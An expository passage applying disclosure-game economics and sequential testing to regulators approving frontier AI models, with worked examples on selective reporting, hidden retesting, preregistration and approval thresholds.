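# Repeated submission of safety evidence to a regulator, with penalties for failed rounds

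## The developer, the regulator and the second attempt

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it in *An FDA for AI?*, a firm must test a product before releasing it, and a public authority uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. New medicines are the standard case. In the United States, a company tests a molecule on animals and then on people, sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a very large file of results, and waits for a decision. Since 2023, researchers, companies and advocacy groups have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models.

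After a refusal, the developer (the party seeking approval) can resubmit with more tests, an altered product, or a better-looking file. If resubmitting is cheap and the developer chooses what goes into the file, an unsafe product might win approval through persistence alone. Most of the theory on this problem comes from economists and statisticians, who usually had sellers, company managers or drug firms in mind. Applying their results to AI developers is an inference, and it is weaker in some places than in others.

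### The order of play

Economists call the basic situation a disclosure game. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019), one party privately receives some evidence and discloses all or part of it, then the other party reads the disclosure and acts. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) adds an earlier move, in which the first party decides what evidence to gather and pays for it. The game described next has a regulator as the reader, and the regulator's refusals need not be final.

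1. The developer learns something about the product's safety in the course of building it.
2. The developer tests the product. The testing is hidden if the regulator learns the number of runs and their results only from what the developer reports.
3. The developer looks at the results and chooses which to submit.
4. The regulator approves or refuses. One submission and one decision make a round, and a failed round is one that ends in refusal.
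5. After a refusal the developer quits, pays whatever penalty allows it to continue, repairs the product, or resubmits.

A penalty here means any loss that a failed round brings beyond the cost of testing, a fine being the simplest example.

The developer's results are assumed to be hard evidence, which the regulator can check and the developer can withhold but not forge. A log of test runs that an outsider can reproduce is hard evidence, while a letter saying that the engineers feel confident is not. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the informed party as having to tell the truth, but not necessarily the whole truth. The developer can therefore mislead the regulator only by selective reporting, submitting favourable results and withholding the others.

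The regulator can make a mistake by approving an unsafe product (a false approval) or by refusing a safe one (a false refusal).

### One test, one decision

Take a product that is safe with probability 0.5 before anyone tests it. A safe product passes the test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one passes with probability 0.2. Approving a safe product gains 1 unit, approving an unsafe one loses 3, and a refusal gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of safety, approval is worth

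p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is zero at p = 0.75. So the regulator approves at 0.75 or above. That figure, the approval threshold, comes entirely from the relative cost of the two errors. In an approve-or-reject game in *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), where both errors cost the same, the threshold is one half.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of safety after a result. For a pass it is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

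Suppose there are 1,000 such products and 500 are safe. If 450 safe products and 100 unsafe ones pass, then 450 of the 550 that pass are safe, which is enough for one honest pass to clear the threshold. Only 50 of the 450 products that fail are safe, so the probability that a product is safe after one failure is 0.11, far below the threshold.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, the ratio of the chance that the product is safe to the chance that it is not. The starting odds are 1. A pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. The regulator needs odds of 3.

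With one honest test per product, the regulator makes 100 false approvals and 50 false refusals in every 1,000 cases. It gains 450 units and loses 300, for a net gain of 150. It would gain 500 if it could see safety directly and lose 1,000 if it approved everything. The test is worth having, but a product that passes has a 0.82 probability of being safe, which is not far above the 0.75 needed to justify approval. Modest doubts about how a product passed are therefore enough to change the decision.

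The regulator could do better by requiring two passes. If the two results are independent given whether the product is safe, 405 safe products and only 20 unsafe ones are approved, for a net gain of 345 before the cost of the extra testing. But after a single pass, the probability that the product is safe is already 0.82, so a regulator considering only that case prefers to approve it. A developer that foresees this will not run the second test. The two-pass rule works only if the regulator has commitment, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it when it would later prefer not to.

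*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) recounts that Glazer and Rubinstein showed in 2004 and 2008 that in certain accept-or-reject games with hard evidence, the deciding party does just as well without commitment. In those games, though, the persuader makes its case once, before a single decision, and does not choose how much evidence to collect. A developer that decides how much to test and can return after a refusal is in a different position.

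### Why silence counts as bad news

Two papers from 1981 explain why, under some conditions, a developer cannot fool a regulator by reporting selectively.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside. He cannot overstate the number, but he may be vague or say nothing. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because they would pay more for seven and a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, they conclude that the box is empty if he says nothing. The seller can work this out too, so he announces the true count.

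Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, and he named a regulated firm facing a regulator as one application. His seller holds a fixed number of data points and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The seller can always reveal everything, so whatever data he holds, the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would support. The buyer understands the seller's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since no estimate is too low, none can be too high either. The buyer ends up assuming the worst about anything missing, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything that matters.

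In the numerical example, if the developer submits an empty file, a regulator that knows it ran exactly one test will infer that the test failed, put the probability of safety at 0.11 and refuse approval. If this reasoning always held, regulators would need to prohibit forgery but would not need to compel disclosure.

Withholding evidence matters more for regulators than for buyers, because a buyer can pay slightly more for slightly better quality, whereas a regulator in the simple game can only approve or refuse. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) shows that having only a few possible actions leaves room for withholding. One of its cases, about a seller and a buyer, applies directly to developers and a regulator. Suppose that developers' full evidence would support probabilities of safety spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the regulator approves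 at 0.75 or above. Every developer above 0.5 submits a file proving only that its figure is at least 0.5. The average of that group is 0.75, so the regulator approves all of them, including those between 0.5 and 0.75 that it would have refused on the full evidence. Developers above 0.75 have no reason to say more because they already have approval, and developers below 0.5 cannot truthfully submit the same file.

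Full disclosure is also a possible outcome of that game, and the best one for the regulator. The theory alone does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur. The manoeuvre cannot work in the pass-or-fail example, because a file that could equally hide a pass or a failure supports only 0.5. The regulator refuses such a file, and developers with a pass show it.

### When the regulator does not know what exists

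Both 1981 results require the regulator to know what evidence the developer could withhold. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom stated explicitly that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that the number of data points could instead be treated as random and impossible to verify, but he did not develop the idea.

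*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers explanations for why company managers often withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. One is that a manager sometimes has no forecast and cannot prove it. A manager with a bad forecast can then keep quiet and pass for someone who has none. Investors mark down the shares when a manager is silent, but by less than if they knew the manager was hiding a bad forecast, because some silent managers have nothing to report.

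Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. Let q be the probability that the informed party has no evidence, x the value that the evidence would support if it exists, F the distribution function of x, and τ the cutoff below which the informed party stays silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a version of the cutoff equation that includes a cost of disclosure. With that cost set to zero it reads

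q(E[x] − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral taken up to τ.

The left side measures how much parties with nothing to report raise the value of silence, and the right side measures how much parties hiding poor results lower it. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is about 0.41 when q = 0.5 and about 0.24 when q = 0.1. As q approaches zero, so does the cutoff, which restores the full-disclosure result. Silence therefore protects parties with bad results best when it is quite plausible that no results exist.

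In the running example, suppose half of all developers have run the test and the regulator cannot tell which half. Out of 1,000 products, 500 have no result and 225 have a failure that the developer hides. Of these 725 silent cases, 275 are safe, a probability of 0.38. Hiding a failure therefore raises the regulator's estimate that the product is safe from 0.11 to 0.38, but approval requires 0.75, so silence alone cannot win approval with these numbers.

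A developer can mislead the regulator by staying silent about a second test. Suppose every developer must submit the result of one test, and one in four also runs a second test in private and submits the result only if it goes well. When the regulator sees a single pass, it has to allow for the chance that the developer is hiding a failure, so its estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.79. It still approves, although the full record of a developer that is hiding a failed second run supports only 0.36. If half of all developers ran second tests, the estimate for a single pass would fall to 0.73, and the regulator would refuse every developer that submitted only one pass, including those that had tested once and reported honestly.

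Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may disclose evidence that things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. An independent test or a whistleblower might have the same effect for a regulator, though this is an inference from their model. Full disclosure can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether evidence exists, such as the cost of disclosing it or readers who don't treat silence as a sign of bad news.

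The obvious remedy for Dye's problem is to make the testing visible, and drug regulators have largely done so. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a firm studying a drug in the United States must register it with the FDA, which then follows the trials at roughly the same time as the firm, though less precisely. They argue that frontier AI does not fit all the assumptions behind this kind of regulation.

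Visible testing may have a drawback. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the decision-maker prefers hidden testing, because a party whose testing is visible can openly choose to learn nothing, and often does. This objection seems weaker when the regulator can refuse anyone who has not tested, as it would in the running example, where an untested product stands at 0.5.

### What the developer brings back

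Suppose the developer's only test failed, the regulator knew this and refused approval, and the developer now returns with a pass. The value of the pass as evidence depends on what changed between the two tests.

If the developer resubmits the same product, its safety has not changed and the old failure still counts. A pass raises the odds that it is safe from 1/8 to 0.56, a probability of 0.36, so the regulator should refuse again. After one failure, it takes three straight passes to clear the threshold, since two raise the probability only to 0.72. This assumes that the runs are independent, and a test repeated under nearly identical conditions gives the regulator less information. A regulator that forgot the first round, or whose rules required it to judge each application on its own, would put the probability at 0.82 after the same single pass and approve.

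If the developer has repaired the product, the earlier failure is partly evidence about a product that no longer exists. If the repair makes an unsafe product safe with probability r and never makes a safe one unsafe, the probability of safety before the new test is 0.11 + 0.89r. A repair with an even chance of working raises it to 0.56, and a pass then raises it to 0.85, so approval is correct. The break-even value of r is about one third. Below that, a pass on the repaired product should not be enough for approval. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the repair as well as a new test result. It also needs some assurance that the developer made the product safer and not just more likely to pass. If the change left the product unsafe but raised its chance of passing to 0.9, a pass would carry no information about safety.

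The developer may also have made a new selection of old results, without running new tests or changing anything. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before opening to outside investors. The investors do not know when the trading began, so the manager can leave out a weak early period. An AI developer could do much the same by choosing which period of testing, or which of several test suites, to report. Milgrom considered a related case in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst one shown.

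When the developer makes a second selection, the regulator has the first file, which neither of those buyers has. If the first file held a failure and the second holds an old pass, the two together support 0.36, exactly as if the developer had run a new test on the same product. Read alone, the second file supports 0.82. To protect itself, the regulator has to store failed submissions and match them to the product when the developer resubmits it.

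Matching a new submission to an earlier failure is easier for some products than for others. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval is workable partly because the product is identifiable. A molecule that fails in one trial is recognisably the same molecule in the next. They also argue that approval regulation may suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A developer can retrain a refused model slightly and submit it under a new name, and the regulator then has to decide whether the old failure still applies.

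## How hidden tests weaken favourable results

Under hidden testing, a developer can repeat a test in private until the product passes, then submit only the pass. The regulator may therefore have no record of the earlier failures, whereas a regulator that keeps its files would know about a failure if it had refused the developer in an earlier round. The developer gains if the regulator assumes the pass came from a single attempt. If the regulator expects repeated attempts, the gain mostly disappears, and developers with safe products can end up worse off than if they had tested in public.

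### Two hidden attempts

In the running example a product is safe with probability 0.5, a safe product passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and the regulator approves at 0.75. Suppose that every developer repeats the test once if the first run fails, and submits a pass if it gets one. An unsafe product fails twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so its developer has a pass to show 36% of the time. A safe product fails twice only 1% of the time. The probability of safety given one reported pass is therefore

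0.99 / (0.99 + 0.36) ≈ 0.73,

and the regulator refuses.

Out of 1,000 products, 495 safe ones and 180 unsafe ones are submitted with a passing result. A regulator that didn't suspect the second run would approve all 675, compared with 550 if each product had one honest test. It would lose 45 units overall instead of gaining 150. Once it knows about the second run, it does better by refusing every product, and then no developer gains. The main losers are the developers of the 450 safe products that would have been approved after one honest test. They would like to promise to test only once, but the regulator has no reason to believe them when testing is hidden.

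With three hidden attempts, a reported pass supports a 0.67 probability of safety. The probability falls to 0.60 with five and 0.53 with ten, which is barely above the regulator's estimate before seeing any evidence.

If the regulator knows that each developer has exactly two attempts, it can ask for two passes, which together support 0.95. A developer that shows only one pass has evidently failed the other run, by the same reasoning as in the full-disclosure argument. Two passes are weaker evidence when the regulator can't tell how many attempts a developer has, or when nothing limits them. If tests were free and unlimited, every developer could eventually produce as many passes as the regulator asked for.

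### What the cost of a test does

In practice, tests cost something. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) shows when this cost is enough to make a selective file persuasive. The paper is about lobbyists and researchers, but its model also fits a developer. In the model, the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each test gives the right answer with probability p. A test costs c, and approval is worth U to the developer whether or not the product is safe. The developer runs tests privately, one at a time, and decides after each result whether to continue. The regulator approves the product if the file contains at least n\* passes, which Felgenhauer and Schulte call the standard of evidence.

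Each failed run makes the developer more pessimistic about the product and about the next run, which costs as much as the last one. After enough failures, it gives up. Developers with unsafe products give up more often, so a file of passes is some evidence that the product is safe. The regulator can't see how many runs failed, but it can infer that the developer did not become discouraged enough to give up.

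The same reasoning applies to the pass rates in the running example if one pass is enough for approval. The first run passes with probability 0.55, so it is worth paying for if the value of approval is more than about 1.8 times the cost of a test. After one failure, the chance of passing the next run drops to 0.28, and the developer tries again only if approval is worth more than 3.6 times the cost of a test. After two failures, the chance is 0.21. A developer that is certain its product is unsafe still has a 0.20 chance of passing each run, so it keeps testing if approval is worth more than five times the cost of a test.

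| Value of approval, in tests | Runs before the developer gives up | Probability of safety after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 3.6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3.6 to 4.7 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 4.7 to 5 | 3 or more | 0.67 or less |
| above 5 | it never gives up | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.75, one pass is enough for approval only in the first row, but the regulator can require two. A developer for which approval is worth four tests then stops immediately if the first run fails, because trying for two more passes is no longer worthwhile. If the first run passes, the developer continues after one failure but stops after a second. Safe products reach the standard 89% of the time and unsafe ones 7% of the time, so a product that meets it has a 0.93 probability of being safe. In 1,000 cases the regulator approves about 446 safe products and 36 unsafe ones, for a net gain of about 338, more than twice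 the gain from one honest test per product.

Suspicion about hidden failures also makes a two-pass rule credible without any promise in advance. With one honest test on file, a regulator that had announced this rule would have preferred to relent, since one honest pass supports 0.82. When failures can be hidden, the regulator has no reason to relent, because a developer that ends up with exactly one pass has stopped after a pass and two failures, which together support only 0.07.

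The regulator has to consider the developer's stakes when setting the standard. In one of Felgenhauer and Schulte's examples, the test is right seven times in eight. If approval is worth about four times the cost of a test, a developer gives up after one failure, and a single reported pass supports 0.875 confidence in its claim. If approval is worth six times the cost, the developer tries a second time after a failure, and the same reported pass supports only 0.81. They conclude that a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a big firm with identical evidence, because the firm would have searched longer for it. Cheaper tests have the same effect as higher stakes. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that faster computers may have led journals to ask for more supporting checks, and note that the average article in *Econometrica*, an economics journal, grew from about 19 pages in 1985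 to 37 in 2009. That growth is consistent with their suggestion, but page counts from one journal are weak evidence for it.

Asking for more passes works only within limits:

- If tests cost nothing, no standard works, because developers meet any standard regardless of safety.
- If approval is worth less than two tests in their model, nobody tests.
- If the test is only slightly better than a coin toss, failures teach the developer very little. For some combinations of stakes and costs, every standard then either stops nobody or stops everybody from testing.
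- If the regulator can read at most N results, persuasion is impossible whenever c ≤ U(1 − p)/N.

The last condition, which matters most when stakes are high, holds when a developer would fill the whole file with passes even if it knew the product was unsafe. In the running example, an unsafe product needs five runs per pass on average, so the condition holds when approval is worth at least the cost of 5N tests. If approval is worth $100 million and a test costs $100,000, a file of 200 passes or fewer carries no information, and even a longer one may not carry enough. The regulator can then only make favourable results harder to get, for instance by accepting only certain kinds of test. Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why researchers distrust new methods, which give their users more ways to search in private. Cheap automated tests of a very valuable AI model look like an unfavourable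 case under this theory, though that application is an inference.

This effect depends on the developer being free to decide after each result whether to test again. As Felgenhauer and Schulte explain, Henry (2009) studied a party that fixes its amount of research in advance. A regulator can then work out how much research such a party would choose, and the full-disclosure argument applies. The regulator can't work this out for a developer that runs another test because the last one failed.

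### When the developer designs the test

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed test. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) lets the developer choose how demanding each test is, which reverses the effect of high stakes.

The natural comparison is a developer that designs one test and must publish the result. If the starting probability that a product is safe is 0.5 and the regulator's threshold for approval is 0.75, the developer's best test is one that safe products always pass and unsafe ones pass a third of the time. A pass then raises the probability of safety to exactly 0.75. The developer wins approval in two cases out of three, and the regulator breaks even. Out of 1,000 products, the regulator gains one unit from each of the 500 safe ones it approves and loses three from each of the roughly 167 unsafe ones. Economists call this approach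 Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow.

Under hidden testing that design fails, since a developer whose product failed could quietly run the test again. To be believed, the developer needs a test so demanding that repeating it after a failure isn't worth the money. In a simplified version, safe products always pass and unsafe ones pass with probability x. After a failure the developer knows that the product is unsafe. If approval is worth U and a test costs c, another run brings in xU on average, so the developer stops if x is no more than c/U. The regulator rejects any test with a higher x. Suppose the product is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. If approval is worth ten tests, x has to be 0.1 or less, so a pass implies at least a 0.91 probability that the product is safe, and the developer wins approval at most 55% of the time. If approval is worth a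 hundred tests, that probability rises to at least 0.99.

This matches what Felgenhauer and Loerke found in general. Compared with public testing, hidden testing leads to fewer approvals and better information, and the quality of decisions rises with the developer's stakes. High stakes weaken the evidence when the test is fixed, but force the developer to choose a better test when it is free to design its own. A regulator would need to know which case applies, and a real developer probably has some freedom over the design but not complete freedom.

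The regulator also has to understand how the test works. In *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, Felgenhauer (2017) added a cost of checking the test's design and found that even a tiny cost makes persuasion impossible under public testing. The developer's best public test leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing, so the regulator gains nothing by checking it and doesn't check. The developer could then substitute an empty test that always yields a pass, so the regulator ignores the result. Persuasion remains possible under hidden testing if the costs of checking and testing are low enough. A regulator that finds an unexpectedly weak design can suspect that the developer is hiding worse results, and refuse approval. Even then, the developer sometimes follows a failed test with an empty one, and the regulator catches this only some of the time.

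### Hidden follow-ups to a public test

Many developers will have some tests that the regulator sees and others that it doesn't. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) studied a developer that commits to one public test, then can run more in private and choose which results to show. They asked when a developer suspected of running hidden follow-up tests does worse than one that could promise not to run any.

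The possibility of hidden tests weakens favourable results only if the regulator is unsure how many follow-up tests the developer can run. If the regulator knows that the developer can run at most three more, the developer runs three meaningless tests and submits all three results, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

In the main example, the regulator has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. These can be thought of as refusal, restricted release and full release. The regulator refuses if the probability of safety is below 1/3, allows full release above 2/3, and chooses restricted release in between. Suppose the probability starts at 1/4. The developer's best public test passes every safe product and two-thirds of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 250 safe and 500 unsafe ones pass. A product that passes therefore has a 1/3 probability of being safe, just enough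 for restricted release, and the developer's average payoff is 1.5.

If half of the developers can run one more test in private, and that test reveals for certain whether the product is safe, then those that have passed the public test have every reason to run it. If the product is safe, the developer shows the proof and moves from 2 to 3. Otherwise it says nothing and hopes to keep the 2. But the regulator can work this out too. Of the 250 safe products, 125 now come with proof. Only 125 of the other 625 products that passed are safe, a probability of 0.2, so the regulator refuses them all. The original plan therefore fails, even for developers that had no second test to run.

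A developer can protect itself by making its public test stricter. If only one in six unsafe products passes, a pass supports a 2/3 probability that the product is safe. That is enough for full release, so a follow-up test would add nothing. In this case, the regulator's suspicion lowers the developer's average payoff from 1.5 to 1.125 but gives the regulator better information.

The effect of hidden tests depends on whether the developer could still gain by proving something more. It could at a probability of 1/3, but not when the regulator can only approve or refuse, because a developer that just reaches the threshold then already has the best outcome available. Dai and colleagues show that in this case the developer can do as well as if it had promised not to test further, however unsure the regulator is about the number of follow-ups. With several grades of approval, the loss is small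 if the regulator is nearly certain of that number, but in their main example a loss is unavoidable if the regulator thinks many different numbers are reasonably likely.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for the developer when all testing is hidden and the number of possible tests is unknown. Their worked example uses the same starting probability, threshold and regulator payoffs as the running example. Suppose the developer can always run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. It designs a test that safe products always pass and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time, runs it as often as it can, and shows the regulator a pass if it gets one. If the test were run only once, a pass would raise the probability that the product is safe to 0.83. With hidden repeats, a third of unsafe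 products get a pass, so the regulator puts the probability at 0.75 and approves. As with a single published test, the developer wins approval two times in three and the regulator only breaks even.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the regulator may conclude from a submission it did not expect. In their main result, Arieli and Stewart let it conclude anything, so it could refuse a developer that unexpectedly submits conclusive proof of safety. That threat keeps the developer from deviating from the plan. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept conclusive proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, the condition they need matches the one Dai and colleagues give for a developer that cares only about the decision. The stricter requirement seems more realistic for a regulator that has to give reasons. For a simple approve-or-refuse decision, the two papers agree.

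Requiring developers to disclose results in order doesn't stop hidden tests from weakening favourable results. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) considers a rule that anyone who submits a result must also submit all earlier ones. Under this rule, a developer can't submit a later pass while hiding an earlier failure, but can still withhold the latest results. Lou's example is a professor who wants a pay rise, has one good result, and secretly runs a decisive second test, planning to report it only if it goes well. The dean gives the first result less weight because there may be a hidden second test. The professor does best to respond by making the first test much stricter, so that weak research passes it one time in sixteen instead of three times in eight.

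### Whether people discount selected results

All of these models assume a regulator that works out what the developer would have hidden. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this assumption in the laboratory with 414 students in New York. In each round a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to another student, the receiver, who then stated a probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when this probability was higher, and the receiver earned more, on average, when it was more accurate.

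Farina and colleagues varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender chose from (the same number as they could show, 10 or 50). Both players knew these numbers. Each student played 30 rounds, and the analysis uses the last 15.

Senders mostly did what the theory predicts. When they could choose from 10 or 50 balls, they nearly always showed as many as allowed, and 56% of all senders showed the best available balls in at least four rounds out of five. But when senders could show three balls out of 50, about 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red and held back when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive the receiver. Holding back cost them money and made the average file more informative than the theory predicts.

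Receivers adjusted for the selection, but too little. When they saw a single A that was the sender's only ball, they guessed 0.82 on average, which is the correct answer. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, their average guess fell to 0.64. If every sender had shown the best ball, the correct answer would have been about 0.50, since almost any draw of 50 balls contains an A. The honest minority of senders made the real figure somewhat higher, so Farina and colleagues also compared the guesses with senders' actual behaviour.

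| Balls shown, and balls to choose from | Fall in the average guess, in points | Fall that would have been correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, compared with 1 of 1 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 of 50, compared with 1 of 1 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 of 10, compared with 3 of 3 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 of 50, compared with 3 of 3 | 28 | 43 |

These figures compare files of the same average quality. Receivers made between about two thirds and four fifths of the necessary correction, so their guesses were still 5 to 12 points too high on average, depending on the treatment. In the running example, an error of that size would often turn a refusal into an approval, because a pass after two hidden attempts supports 0.73, two points below the threshold.

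Selection sometimes made the evidence much less informative. The correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders showed all three of their balls, but 0.15 when they chose three out of 50 to show. Choosing three out of 10 did not reduce the correlation, which was 0.62, because a sender who could find nothing better than Bs and Cs among 10 balls revealed a lot about the urn.

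The policy results are a little discouraging for a regulator. Requiring senders to fill the file would change almost nothing where selection is the problem, because they fill it anyway. Farina and colleagues discuss larger files as a possible remedy, but warn that these could do harm if the reader's attention is limited. In the experiment, increasing the file from one ball to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had 10 to choose from, but made no measurable difference when they had 50. The receivers were students playing for about $30 a session, and a professional reviewer may well be more suspicious. But the students knew exactly how many balls the sender had, whereas a regulator facing hidden testing doesn't know how many tests were run.

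### What preregistration repairs

The obvious remedy is to make developers announce each test before they run it. Many scientists already do this, and call it preregistration. In its strong form, the regulator ignores results from unannounced tests. This completely resolves the two-attempt problem in the running example. One pass supports 0.82 if the developer announced only one run, but 0.36 if the developer announced two, because the regulator knows what happened in the other run. *Preregistration and reproducibility*, by Strømland, makes the corresponding argument for experimental economics. When studies are too small to detect effects reliably, selective reporting greatly exaggerates the effects, and registering the studies first could prevent this.

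An official pass remains good evidence of safety after private rehearsals, provided the private and official tests are independent given the product's safety. Suppose each developer first tests once in private, and registers an official test only if the product passed. Of 1,000 products, 450 safe and 100 unsafe ones reach the official test, and 405 and 20 of them pass it. A product that passes officially now has a 0.95 probability of being safe, so the rehearsal has helped the regulator by keeping out products that failed in private. If developers instead rehearse until they get a private pass, their products still face a fresh official test, and the probability after an official pass is still 0.82. But if a developer learns from rehearsals which official test an unsafe product is likely to pass, the official result is much weaker evidence.

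Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, points out that preregistration doesn't change what scientists want. The same is true of developers, and one that can no longer search for good results may look for other methods. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and manipulation with preregistration*, modelled a sender who can either run private experiments or produce an uninformative result by manipulation. He argues that requiring preregistration can discourage repeated searching for a favourable result, but can also lead to faked studies, which do more harm. A result found by searching, unlike a fabricated one, still carries a little information as long as searching takes resources. The models in this section assume hard evidence, which rules out fabrication, so a regulator that relies on preregistration also needs a way to check that the tests took place as reported.

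### When an observed developer stops too early

A developer that must reveal every test result may also choose to test less. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) gives exact conditions under which, for this reason, hidden testing is better for both the developer and the regulator. The paper mainly applies its model to drug companies that study a medicine already on the market while the regulator decides whether to withdraw it, but the model applies equally to a first approval.

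Testing is free in her model but has to end at a deadline T. Developer and regulator both want a safe product approved and an unsafe one refused, since an unsafe product may lead to lawsuits or harm the developer's reputation. But the regulator approves at a probability of safety s_R, while the developer would approve at a lower one, s_D. Decisive proof of safety arrives at random at a rate λ₁ if the product is safe, and decisive proof of danger at a lower rate λ₀ if it is unsafe. Because proof of safety tends to arrive faster, the probability of safety falls gradually from its starting value q as long as no proof of either kind arrives.

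Suppose q is above s_R, so that the regulator would approve without any tests. An observed developer can safely test until the probability has drifted down to s_R, which takes

t\* = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(s_R/(1 − s_R))] / (λ₁ − λ₀).

At that moment it has to choose. If it stops, it gets approval. If it continues, it might discover that the product is dangerous, which it would want to know. But it might also find nothing, and then the regulator refuses a product that the developer still wants to release. A developer with a low enough standard therefore stops. The condition is

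s_D/(1 − s_D) ≤ [s_R/(1 − s_R)] × e^(−λ₁(T − t\*)).

Under hidden testing, the same developer has no reason to stop, so it tests until the deadline and comes forward only if it finds proof of danger. The regulator can approve if the developer stays silent, because silence now means that the developer searched until the deadline and found no such proof. This works as long as s_R/(1 − s_R) is no more than [q/(1 − q)] × e^(λ₀T).

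Suppose the starting probability is 0.8, the regulator's threshold is 0.75 and the deadline is two years, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.5 per year. Without news, the probability for an observed developer falls to the threshold after about seven months, and the developer stops there if its own standard is below 0.42. By then it has caught a quarter of the unsafe products, compared with the 63% it would have caught in two years of hidden testing. The next table applies this to 1,000 products, of which 200 are unsafe. The regulator gains 1 unit for each safe product it approves and loses 3 for each unsafe one.

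| Developer's own standard | Testing | Unsafe products approved | Safe products refused | Regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.42 | observed | 150 | 0 | 350 |
| below 0.42 | hidden | 74 | 0 | 579 |
| 0.42 to 0.60 | observed | 0 | 108 | 692 |
| 0.42 to 0.60 | hidden | 74 | 0 | 579 |

Hidden testing halves the number of false approvals for the less careful developer, without preventing the approval of any safe product. The regulator does better by watching the more careful developer's tests, because that developer tests until the deadline either way and hidden testing only lets it withhold inconclusive results. Somewhat paradoxically, the regulator should therefore not watch the tests of the developer whose standards are further from its own.

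Hidden testing benefits the regulator only if three conditions hold. First, the regulator must already lean towards approval, which it doesn't in the running example, where the starting probability is 0.5. Second, the developer must care about safety to some extent. Herresthal notes that if the developer wants approval whatever the truth, as in nearly all the other models in this section, hidden and observed testing give the same result. Third, an absence of news must be a bad sign. If it is a good sign, an observed developer never has a reason to stop early, so the regulator can't gain by not observing the tests. Hidden testing also has a second possible outcome, in which the regulator treats silence as grounds for refusal and everything proceeds as if the tests were observed.

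*Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on a related problem, found a similar result for the first condition. Researchers in the experiment could use private information to choose a favourable sample. Evaluators benefited from this when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, but were worse off when they leaned against approval.

In an extension of the model, the regulator sees the full record with a fixed probability that both sides know in advance, much like a random audit. The best probability is the highest one at which the developer keeps testing. For a developer with a standard of 0.25 in the example above, that is about 30%, and it raises the regulator's net gain from 579 to about 613. The further the developer's standard is below the regulator's, the rarer the audits must be.

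## Where to set the approval threshold when every result is visible

A regulator that can enforce registration and reporting sees each test result as it arrives. The developer cannot hide a failure, but it still decides when to stop testing. It can quit when the results are bad and apply for approval as soon as they are good enough. The approval threshold therefore affects both which products the regulator approves and how long developers keep testing.

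### Wald's two boundaries

The theory starts from a problem with only one party. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* traces this problem to Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who worked for a US government statistics group during the Second World War. Abraham Wald solved it by treating testing as a sequence of decisions. After each result, the statistician approves, refuses or pays for another test.

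The best rule has two boundaries on the probability that the product is safe. The statistician approves at the upper one, gives up at the lower one, and keeps testing in between. The decision depends only on the current probability, not on the order of the results.

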